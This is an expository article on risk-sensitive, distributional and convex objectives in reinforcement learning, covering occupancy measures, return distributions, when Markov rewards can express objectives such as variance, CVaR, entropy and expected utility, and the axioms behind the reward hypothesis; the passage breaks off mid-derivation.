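# Risk-sensitive, distributional and convex objectives in reinforcement learning

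## Expected reward, return distributions and state visitation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, a robot, a controller) learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action, it receives a numerical reward. In the standard problem, the agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards on average. Risk-sensitive, distributional and convex objectives change this goal. Some penalize the spread of the sum or its worst outcomes. Others score how often the agent visits each situation instead of the sum, which suits tasks such as exploring a building or copying an expert.

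### Decision processes, policies and the return

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p_0(s)$ of starting in each state, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state must therefore include everything from the past that affects what happens next. If a flat battery can strand a delivery robot, its position alone is not enough, because two robots in the same corridor with different charges face different futures. Position and battery charge together may be enough.

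A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. It may choose at random, taking action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, or it may be deterministic and always take the same action in the same state. A history-dependent policy may also use anything that happened earlier in the episode. One might expect memory to help, but for the standard objective it does not: some stationary policy is always optimal, a classical result that Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) restate in their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. (When an episode has a fixed number of steps, the best action can change as the end approaches. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore let the policy have a separate rule for each step. Counting the step number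 as part of the state comes to the same thing.)

The return is the sum of rewards along one run through the process:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. If episodes are sure to end, $\gamma$ can be 1, which makes the return an undiscounted sum of rewards. Because the process and the policy may both involve chance, the return $G$ is random, and the standard objective is its expectation, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

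Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, as cited in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward signal. Researchers have since worked out the conditions under which this is true, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward function as notation whose meaning is a preference among ways of behaving. The hypothesis makes two separate commitments. It considers only the expected return, so the spread of the return has no weight. It also adds up rewards fixed in advance, so the worth of visiting a state cannot depend on how often the agent visits it.

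### Three distributions

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. Under a policy $\pi$, a trajectory that ends in state $s_H$ has probability

$$\Pr(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$; for a stationary policy only its last entry, $s_t$, matters. These probabilities make up the trajectory distribution. It contains everything there is to know about how the policy behaves in the process, and it is far too large to handle directly. With ten states, two actions and twenty steps there can be $20^{20}$ sequences of state-action pairs, roughly a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Practical objectives work with a summary.

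One summary is the return distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of $G$. It is the main subject of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023), the standard book on methods that learn more about the return than its mean. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for choosing policies by features of the distribution other than its mean, such as tail averages.

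The other summary is the occupancy measure, the share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1. For fixed-length episodes, one drops the discount and divides by the number of steps. Some papers omit the normalising factor, so $d_\pi$ then counts expected visits.

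The return distribution and the occupancy measure both summarize the same trajectory distribution. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible sum of rewards along a trajectory. The occupancy measure averages visits over all trajectories, so it cannot be used to recover which visits occurred in the same trajectory.

### Expected return as a linear function of occupancy

For expected return, the loss does no harm. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

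$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, r(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a).$$

The first equality writes the expected reward at each step as a weighted average over state-action pairs. The second swaps the order of the two sums and adds up the time the policy spends at each pair. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the same identity, with the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ absorbed into the definition of $J$. Expected return is therefore the sum of reward times occupancy over all pairs. This makes it linear in the occupancy measure, so an occupancy halfway between two others has the average of their returns.

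An agent cannot have just any occupancy it likes, because it has to get to a state before it can spend time there. In the discounted case the constraints are $d(s,a) \ge 0$ and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a').$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side is the weight $s$ receives from starting there plus the weight that flows in from state-action pairs. Any $d$ that satisfies these equations comes from a policy, which we can recover by setting $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d(s,a')$ in every state that is visited and choosing any action probabilities elsewhere.

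The set of occupancy measures is bounded and defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so it is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this as follows. Suppose that a deterministic policy's occupancy were a mixture of two different occupancies. In every state it visits, the deterministic policy gives zero weight to all actions but one. Weights cannot be negative, so both occupancies in the mixture must also give those actions zero weight. They therefore choose the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they reach, so they have the same occupancy as that policy, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Conversely, every corner of a polytope is the single best point for some linear function,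 which here means some reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be the occupancy of such a policy.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the result for long-run averages in processes where every stationary policy settles into a single recurring set of states. Policies at neighbouring corners then differ in the action taken in just one state, and a policy can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Choosing the two actions with equal probability gives the midpoint of the edge only if both policies visit that state equally often. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that several deterministic policies can share a corner when the horizon is finite. Policies that differ only in states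 they never reach are an easy example.

In the standard problem, expected reward is a linear function of occupancy. A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner, so a deterministic policy is enough. If the process is fully known, finding that corner is a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. A curved function of occupancy may peak in the interior, in which case the best stationary policy must randomise.

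It also explains why memory cannot improve expected return. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions that discounting guarantees, every history-dependent policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy and therefore the same expected return. Their example has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". One policy continues nine times and then stops. Without discounting, its stationary counterpart stops with probability 1/10 at every step. Both make nine "continue" moves and one "stop" on average, but every run of the first policy lasts exactly ten steps, while runs of the second may last one step or fifty. If each step gives a reward of 1, the two policies have the same mean return but very different return distributions.

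### Three policies with one occupancy measure

A smaller example, an episode with two steps and no discounting, can be calculated in full. The agent starts in state Low, with reward 0, or state High, with reward 1, each with probability 1/2. It has no choice of action in either state, and both lead to state Middle. There it picks action A, with reward 0, or action B, with reward 1, and the episode ends.

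Consider three policies. The first flips a fair coin at Middle. The second picks B only after a 0, to make up for a bad start. The third picks B only after a 1, which adds to a good start. The second and third are history-dependent, since Middle is the same state however the agent arrived.

| Policy at Middle | Possible runs | Returns | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | Low-A, Low-B, High-A, High-B (1/4 each) | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
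| B only after a 0 | Low-B, High-A (1/2 each) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only after a 1 | Low-A, High-B (1/2 each) | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under all three policies, the agent visits Low in half of the episodes and High in the other half, and it takes A and B equally often. Each of these four accounts for 1/4 of the steps, since an episode has two steps. The occupancy measures are therefore identical, and weighting the rewards by the per-episode frequencies gives the same mean return: $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$.

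The variances differ because of something that occupancy leaves out. Call the first reward $X$ and the second $Y$. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has variance 1/4, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(X+Y) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance measures how much the two rewards vary together. It is 0 for the coin, −1/4 for the policy that compensates and +1/4 for the policy that piles up, so the variances of the return are 0.5, 0 and 1, respectively. The occupancy measure determines how often $X$ and $Y$ are each 1, but not how often they are both 1 in the same episode.

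The polytope here is a line segment, parameterized by the probability $q$ of taking B. Its endpoints are "always A" ($q=0$) and "always B" ($q=1$), and expected return is $\tfrac12 + q$. All three policies are at the midpoint. None of them is optimal for expected return, since "always B" earns 1.5, but all three would be optimal if B used up a scarce part and the agent could take it in at most half of its episodes. Because the three policies have the same occupancy measure but different variances, variance cannot be a function of this occupancy measure, convex or otherwise.

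Splitting the state Middle into "Middle after 0" and "Middle after 1" fixes this, because all three policies become stationary, each with a different occupancy measure. Ávila Pires and colleagues use the same idea more generally. They add to the state a running account of past rewards, which they call stock, because for many objectives on the return distribution no stationary policy on the original states is optimal.

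Conversely, the return distribution does not determine the occupancy measure, because returns do not show which states and actions produced the reward. If we add a third action C that also gives a reward of 1, and a policy takes C wherever it would have taken B, its return distribution stays the same but its occupancy measure changes.

### Two departures from expected reward

Expected return is the mean of the return distribution and also a linear function of the occupancy measure, which gives two ways to generalize it. The first is to keep the sum of rewards but optimize a feature of the return distribution other than its mean. The second is to apply a nonlinear function to the occupancy measure, which is still an average over trajectories.

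Aims of the first sort arise in ordinary planning. A commuter with a fixed starting time may prefer a train that always takes 40 minutes to a car that takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 80 on the fifth. Both average 40 minutes, but the train's travel time has no variance. A couple saving for retirement would not mind variance that came from a surprisingly large pension. They want to limit how bad the worst outcomes are, for example by improving the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases, which conditional value-at-risk measures.

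The two aims can conflict even in the small example. "Always B" returns 1 or 2, and the compensating policy always returns 1. Someone who wants the lowest variance picks the compensating policy, although "always B" never does worse, while someone who looks only at the tail has no reason to pick it.

Exploration and imitation belong to the second departure. Lin and colleagues treat both, along with standard reinforcement learning, as maximising a concave function of occupancy. The function is linear in standard reinforcement learning, but exploration and imitation objectives generally cannot be written as the expected sum of any fixed rewards. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives an exploration example in which a robot should divide its time as evenly as it can among three rooms. A fixed bonus for the third room would be a poor substitute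 for this objective, because visiting that room helps only while the robot has spent too little time there.

In their example, the passage to the third room may also wreck the robot. A cautious policy that alternates between the two safe rooms gets the same middling score every time, while a bold one scores better when the crossing succeeds and worse when it fails. Santos and colleagues therefore compute the occupancy of each run and apply a risk measure to the distribution of the resulting scores, so the two departures can be combined. The choice between average and single-run occupancy matters even without danger, because a robot that picks a room at random each day and stays there has a perfectly even occupancy on average but doesn't explore on any day.

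A learner driver can imitate an instructor by spending the same share of time in each lane, driving at the same speeds on the same roads and checking the mirrors as often. The learner needs only the instructor's frequencies, not a numerical reward. How good the copy is depends on what the state includes. An instructor who follows the compensating policy has the same occupancy measure as a beginner who flips coins, so the beginner already counts as a perfect match by that measure.

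## What it means for a reward function to express an objective

Whether a Markov reward can express an objective depends on what the reward has to reproduce. If a reward function is notation for a preference, as Abel and Ho propose, two reward functions that rank all policies alike mean the same thing. A designer may need less than the full ranking if only the best policy matters, or more if the same reward has to work for a robot in buildings it has never entered. Apparent disagreements about what rewards can express often arise because authors require the reward to reproduce different things.

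### Five requirements and a choice between two states

A very small problem is enough to tell the requirements apart. An agent makes one move, to state L with probability $p$ or to state R with probability $1-p$, and the episode ends. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the visited state,

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Entropy measures how even a probability distribution is. Here it is 0 if the agent always goes the same way and peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when $p = 1/2$.

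A Markov reward for this problem consists of two numbers, $r_L$ and $r_R$, and its expected value $p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_R$ is linear in $p$. The optimal policy is "always L" if $r_L$ is larger and "always R" if $r_R$ is larger. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, so the even mixture is never the only optimum.

| What the reward has to do | Result for the entropy of L and R |
|---|---|
| Make the desired policy one of the optimal ones | Possible, but only with equal rewards |
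| Make the desired policies optimal and no others | Impossible |
| Rank all policies as the objective does | Impossible |
| Give every trajectory a chosen transformation of its original return | Does not apply, since a single run has no spread |
| Meet one of these requirements in every environment with one reward | Possible only for the weakest, with a constant reward |

No reward function can express the entropy ranking, because "always L" and "always R" have equal entropy and every mixture of them has more. Expected reward is linear in the mixing probability, so if the two policies have equal expected reward, every mixture has the same expected reward too.

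The requirement on trajectories works for objectives that score each run separately, such as the square root of the return. State entropy, however, is a property of the policy. When each run visits only one state, every run has an entropy of 0. A reward of 0 everywhere matches those scores but does not favor policies with higher entropy.

The right reward depends on the environment. Suppose the floor is slippery and an agent that heads for R ends up in L half of the time. The chance of reaching R then lies between 0 and 1/2. Entropy rises with that chance throughout this range, so a reward of 1 for R ranks all policies as entropy does. If instead an agent that heads for L ends up in R half of the time, the reward has to go to L, so no single reward ranks the policies correctly on both floors.

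Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. But no single reward function expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on the environment.

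### The gradient of a convex objective as a reward

The equal rewards that make the even mixture optimal are an instance of a general construction. Suppose the aim is to minimise a convex, differentiable function $f$ of the occupancy measure $d$, such as negative entropy, over the polytope $\mathcal{K}$ of achievable occupancies. At a minimum $d^*$, no small step towards another occupancy can lower $f$:

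$$\nabla f(d^*) \cdot (d - d^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } d \in \mathcal{K}.$$

If the reward is $r = -\nabla f(d^*)$, the inequality becomes $r \cdot d^* \ge r \cdot d$ for every occupancy $d$. The optimum $d^*$ of the convex objective is therefore also an optimum of the standard problem of maximizing expected reward.

The optimum $d^*$ need not be the only maximizer of this reward. For L and R, $f(d) = d_L \ln d_L + d_R \ln d_R$, and both partial derivatives at the even mixture equal $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$. The reward is therefore −0.31 in either state, and every policy earns it, including "always L", which has the lowest possible entropy. This happens whenever the optimum lies inside the polytope, because a linear function with a maximum at an interior point is constant. If the optimum lies inside a face, the expected reward is constant along that face. The gradient can single out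 the optimum only at a corner, where a deterministic policy is already optimal. The designer also has to solve the original problem first, because computing the reward requires knowing $d^*$.

Zahavy and colleagues prove a lemma that, for some process and some convex objective, no stationary reward has exactly the same optimal occupancies as the objective. The proof uses negative entropy, which may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas every reward has one. A stationary reward can still match a convex objective in some cases, such as the slippery floor. Their algorithm avoids the limit by changing the reward from round to round and averaging the resulting policies.

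### Sets of acceptable policies

If the target is a single deterministic stationary policy, a suitable reward gives 0 for the policy's own action in each state and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate work out in an appendix which larger sets of policies can be the optimal set of some reward. If a policy has to be optimal from every state, each such set is defined by one or more good actions in each state and contains every policy, deterministic or random, that uses only those actions. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability therefore cannot be the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes it optimal also makes always playing rock optimal.

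Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximises whatever reward she writes down. Alice's task may be a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial ranking of such policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind of task they prove that some environment and some task exist for which no Markov reward works. (Abel and Ho's informal restatement is too strong, since it places an inexpressible set of policies in every finite environment. With one state and two actions there are only three non-empty sets of deterministic policies, and each has a reward.)

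Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts the policies that take different actions in the two states. In the simplest version, the agent visits each state once. Let action $i$ earn $x_i$ in one state and action $j$ earn $y_j$ in the other. The two acceptable policies earn $x_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 + y_1$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_2 + y_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. A reward function cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid for a similar reason, since whether moving left is acceptable in one cell depends on what the agent does in the others.

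Alice can relax her requirement that all acceptable policies be exactly optimal, and let their values differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. Suppose she accepts every policy except "action 2 in both states". The strict requirement can't be met, because a reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. The relaxed requirement can be met by giving action 2 slightly less reward in both states. But it still can't be met for the task of choosing different actions in the two states.

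In a known finite environment, Alice can find out in polynomial time whether any reward expresses a set of acceptable policies. The algorithm computes state visit frequencies for each acceptable policy and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear programme then looks for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours. Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. These shares depend on how the sets were drawn, so they are weak evidence about the tasks that people actually set, but the results show that failures also occur outside contrived examples.

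### Transformations of the return

A designer who dislikes risk might want to replace the return $G$ with a concave function of it, such as $\sqrt{G}$, so that each further unit of return counts for less. Could a second reward function produce this transformed return as an ordinary discounted sum?

Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions have the same discount factor $\gamma \ge 0.5$, and their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ put all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order, then $G_1 = a + b\,G_2$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$. Exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities, the standard models of risk aversion, do not transform the return in this way, so no reward function with the same discount factor can express them.

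To see why, suppose three state-action pairs have rewards 0, $x$ and 1. Repeating the middle pair forever gives a return of $x/(1-\gamma)$, and some sequence of only the worst and best pairs has the same return. A second reward function that orders sequences the same way must also give these two sequences equal returns, so its reward for the middle pair must lie a fraction $x$ of the way from its reward for the worst pair to its reward for the best.

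The condition on the discount guarantees that the tying sequence exists. At $\gamma = 0.5$, taking the best pair at suitable steps gives any return between 0 and 2, just as binary digits can represent any fraction. At $\gamma = 0.4$ there is a gap, because taking the best pair at the first step gives at least 1 and skipping it gives at most $0.4 + 0.16 + \ldots \approx 0.67$.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition, but it does need some condition of this kind. At $\gamma = 0.1$, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 order all sequences exactly as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 do, yet neither return is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. The orderings match because the first step at which two sequences differ always decides which ranks higher. The rewards at that step differ by at least 0.4, and all later differences together, discounted to that step, come to at most about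 0.11. Discount factors in practice are usually 0.9 or more, so this example has little practical importance.

The other, more important condition is that the theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including those that the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and nothing more happens at the end of a branch, a reward function can express any transformation of the return, because each state identifies everything that came before. In the two-step episode with Low, High and Middle, action B after Low raises the return from 0 to 1 and its square root by 1. After High, B raises the return from 1 to 2 and its square root by only 0.41. If Middle is a single state, the reward function can give B only one reward there, so it cannot match both increases in the square root. Splitting Middle into two states according to the first reward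 turns the environment into a tree, and B can then have a different reward in each state.

Skalse and Abate do not consider this much of an exception, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would produce different behaviour in other environments. Their objection is fair if the reward has to work in more than one environment. For a designer with one known environment, the tree does solve the problem, though its number of states may grow exponentially with episode length.

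### Five axioms behind a Markov reward

An earlier workshop version of their argument had the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Bowling and colleagues are more conciliatory and list exactly what a preference must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and write $A \succsim B$ if $A$ is at least as good as $B$. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ means drawing a history from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $C$ otherwise. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

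- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

A preference satisfies all four if and only if some utility function $u$ on histories represents it by its expectation. Nothing so far makes $u$ a sum of Markov rewards. For that, Bowling and colleagues add temporal γ-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ be the distribution $A$ with the transition $t$ placed in front of every history. The axiom requires

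$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} A,$$

where $\sim$ means "equally good" and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may differ between transitions. In terms of utility, this is $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$: putting $t$ in front shrinks the gap between $A$ and $B$ by the factor $\gamma(t)$. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, and $r(t)$ stands for the utility of $t$ alone, then

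$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the recursion for a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient. If $\gamma(t)$ may exceed 1, Bowling and colleagues show that the fifth is equivalent to a simpler condition, memorylessness: adding the same first step to two prospects never changes which is better. Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt the fifth axiom to return distributions with a fixed discount. Given the other four, it then holds exactly when multiplying all returns by the discount leaves their ranking unchanged.

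Giving up continuity is a mild departure and loses less than giving up independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem by Melvin Hausner in which utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. For instance, safety might come first, with speed only breaking ties. The paper characterises the vector rewards that result when preferences are memoryless, and shows that optimal policies keep many of their usual properties.

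### Variance, CVaR and expected utility under independence

To test independence, we can mix each of two options, $A$ and $B$, half and half with the same third option, $C$, and check that their ranking does not change. In the table, "0 or 3" means a return of 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2, and CVaR is the average of the worst half of returns.

| Score | Returns of A, B and C | Scores of A and B | Scores after mixing with C |
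|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | 2; 1; 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0.25 |
| CVaR at level 1/2 | 1; 0 or 3; 10 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Expected square root | 1; 0 or 3; 10 | 1 and 0.87 | 2.08 and 2.01 |

Under the variance penalty, a sure return of 2 ranks above a sure return of 1. If each is mixed with 0 with equal probability, the 2 becomes a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1, the 1 becomes a gamble with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and the ranking reverses. Variance alone also fails, because both sure returns have variance 0 but their mixtures have different variances.

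Before the mixing, CVaR averages over only the worse half of $B$, where the return is 0. After the mixing, the return of 10 occupies the better half of the distribution, so the worse half contains all of $B$. CVaR is then the average of 0 and 3, or 1.5, which is greater than 1.

The expected square root keeps its ranking, as any expected utility must. The expectation of a mixture is the average of the two expectations, and $C$ adds the same amount to both sides. What the square root violates is memorylessness. It prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3, but if 10 has already come in, it prefers the gamble, 3.38 to 3.32. There is one notable exception among curved utilities. For the undiscounted return, $u = 1 - e^{-\alpha G}$ with $\alpha > 0$ satisfies the recursion

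$$u(t \cdot h) = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r(t)}\right) + e^{-\alpha r(t)}\,u(h).$$

With non-negative rewards, exponential utility can be written as a Markov reward with a discount that depends on the transition, so all five axioms hold. Skalse and Abate exclude it because they hold the discount fixed.

Constraints also break independence. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, the agent maximises one reward while a second must not be negative on average. Suppose $B$ always earns (1, −1), while $A$ earns (1, −1) or (0, 1) with equal probability. $A$ averages (0.5, 0) and is preferred because $B$ violates the constraint. If each is mixed half and half with an option that always earns (0, 1), $A$ averages (0.25, 0.5) and $B$ averages (0.5, 0). Both now satisfy the constraint, and $B$ is preferred because its first reward is higher.

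Entropy violates independence in the same way. "Always L" and "always R" both have entropy 0, but mixing "always L" evenly with "always R" gives entropy 0.69, while mixing "always R" with itself gives 0. This is awkward for the many algorithms that add a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choice of action. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concedes that the bonus violates independence at every choice, and proposes applying the axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The ability to choose may be worth more than receiving the same outcomes by lottery.

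Pitis then adds conditions on how the agent chooses. The main one is that the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. A companion condition ties an action's probability to the value that the agent would lose without it. For three or more actions, these conditions and a requirement that better actions be more likely and never hurt allow only one choice rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, and only an entropy bonus. Pitis calls the companion condition strong and says that much of the result depends on it. With this bonus and equal rewards, the even mixture of L and R becomes the only optimum. But the bonus is part of the objective, not the reward, and in longer problems it concerns the actions chosen, not the states visited. The argument therefore justifies a different objective without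 making entropy expressible as a Markov reward.

### Rewards on the full history

A reward that may depend on the whole history is much more flexible. Bowling and colleagues define it, for a transition $t$ after a history $h$, as the gain in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Summing this reward along a run cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the complete history. Any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including every expected utility of the return, therefore has such a reward. In the square-root example, the reward for B is 1 after Low and 0.41 after High.

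No reward function can express variance or CVaR, even if the reward depends on the full history. Under any such reward, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so mixing each of two options with the same third option in the same proportion cannot reverse their order, but it did reverse their order under both scores in the table.

For example, suppose a coin flip ends half of all runs with a return of 0, and in the other half the agent chooses between a sure 2 and a sure 1. Mean minus variance favours planning to take the 1, although without the coin it would favour the 2. If the coin's other side paid 2 instead of 0, planning to take the 2 would again be best, with a score of 2 against 1.25. The best choice therefore depends on what the other side of the coin would have paid, which the agent's history does not record. Bowling and colleagues consider this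 hard to defend as a feature of a goal, and harder to defend than a plain rejection of independence. Someone who cares about the spread of outcomes across a fleet of robots might disagree.

They also discuss a variance penalty in the Low–High example, where they attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and suggest a richer state as the remedy. Once the state records the first reward, a reward function can make the right policy optimal by rewarding B after Low and A after High. It still can't reproduce the ranking of all policies, because the variance penalty also violates independence, and a richer state does not fix that.

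Full histories are also hard to use in practice, because their number grows exponentially with episode length. A short summary is often enough. For an expected utility of the undiscounted return, it consists of the current state and the reward collected so far. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) derives the smallest sufficient summary for a broad class of preferences over finite horizons. The construction merges two histories if they end in the same state, make every common future plan equally good, and remain equivalent after any common next step. Haskell assumes that a plan that is better after every possible next event is also better now. The coin game violates this assumption, so the result does not provide a summary for a variance penalty on the total return.

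### Is the right optimum enough?

A defender of reward can reply that the agent only needs to end up with good behaviour, so it doesn't matter how the reward ranks policies that nobody will use. If the desired policy is deterministic and stationary, some reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate agree that if expressing an objective only means making the desired policy optimal, the question of whether a reward can do so is close to trivial.

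They answer that training rarely reaches an optimum. In robotics, for example, the globally best policy usually can't be found, so the designer gets an imperfect policy, and the reward determines which one. Abel and colleagues use a small grid with a goal and a fire to make a related point. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else makes the direct route optimal, but it also gives the same score to an agent that walks into the fire as to one that never leaves the start. An agent that has not yet found the goal therefore has no reason to avoid the fire.

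The answer is persuasive, but it supports a weaker requirement than the one Skalse and Abate adopt. The reward has to correctly rank the policies that training might produce, which need not be all policies. In the Low–High example, an agent without memory that picks B with probability $q$ has an expected square root of $0.5 + 0.71q$, so a reward of 1 for B ranks all such agents correctly. It fails only for agents that remember the first reward. It gives the same value to picking B only after a low first reward and picking B only after a high one, although their expected square roots are 1 and 0.71.

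For entropy, the defence fails even if training is perfect. The even mixture of L and R is optimal only if the reward is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, because always going left also maximises it.

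## Expected utility of the return

Expected utility is easier to handle than state entropy because it gives each run its own score. The designer picks an increasing function $u$, applies it to the return $G$ at the end of each run, and maximises the average score, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(G)]$. With $u(G) = G$, this is the standard objective.

### Concave utilities

A concave utility, such as the square root, makes the objective risk-averse. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a sure 50 with a 5% chance of 1000. Both have a mean of 50, but the expected square root is 7.07 for the sure amount and only 1.58 for the lottery. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[u(G)] \le u(\mathbb{E}[G])$ for any concave utility $u$ and any return $G$, so a gamble never ranks above a sure payment of its mean.

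Squaring the expected utility of 1.58 gives 2.5, the sure return that would be exactly as good as the lottery. Economists call this return, $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(G)])$, the certainty equivalent. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, $-u''(G)/u'(G)$, measures how sharply a utility bends at a given return. For the square root it is $1/(2G)$, so risk aversion decreases as the return grows. Many people would find that reasonable for money, but it makes the objective harder to optimise.

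### A choice that depends on past reward

Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, after which the episode ends. With a square-root utility, the agent prefers the certain reward if it has collected nothing so far. If it has already collected 4, it prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of $(\sqrt4 + \sqrt7)/2 \approx 2.32$, compared with $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ for the certain reward. The preference switches at a collected reward of 1/8.

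Now suppose the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and reaches the same state, Choice, in either case.

| Policy at Choice | Mean return | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 3 | 1.62 |
| Always gamble | 3.5 | 1.59 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 4 | 3.25 | 1.66 |

A policy that depends only on the current state must act the same way after both arrivals. Whatever its probability of gambling, its score lies between 1.59 and 1.62, so no such policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate give this dependence on past reward as the intuition for their theorem on transformations of the return.

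### Adding the collected reward to the state

The remedy is to let the policy see the total. The new state is the pair $(s, y)$, where $y$ is the reward collected so far. The agent earns nothing along the way and receives $u(y)$ when the episode ends. Without discounting, the best achievable score then satisfies

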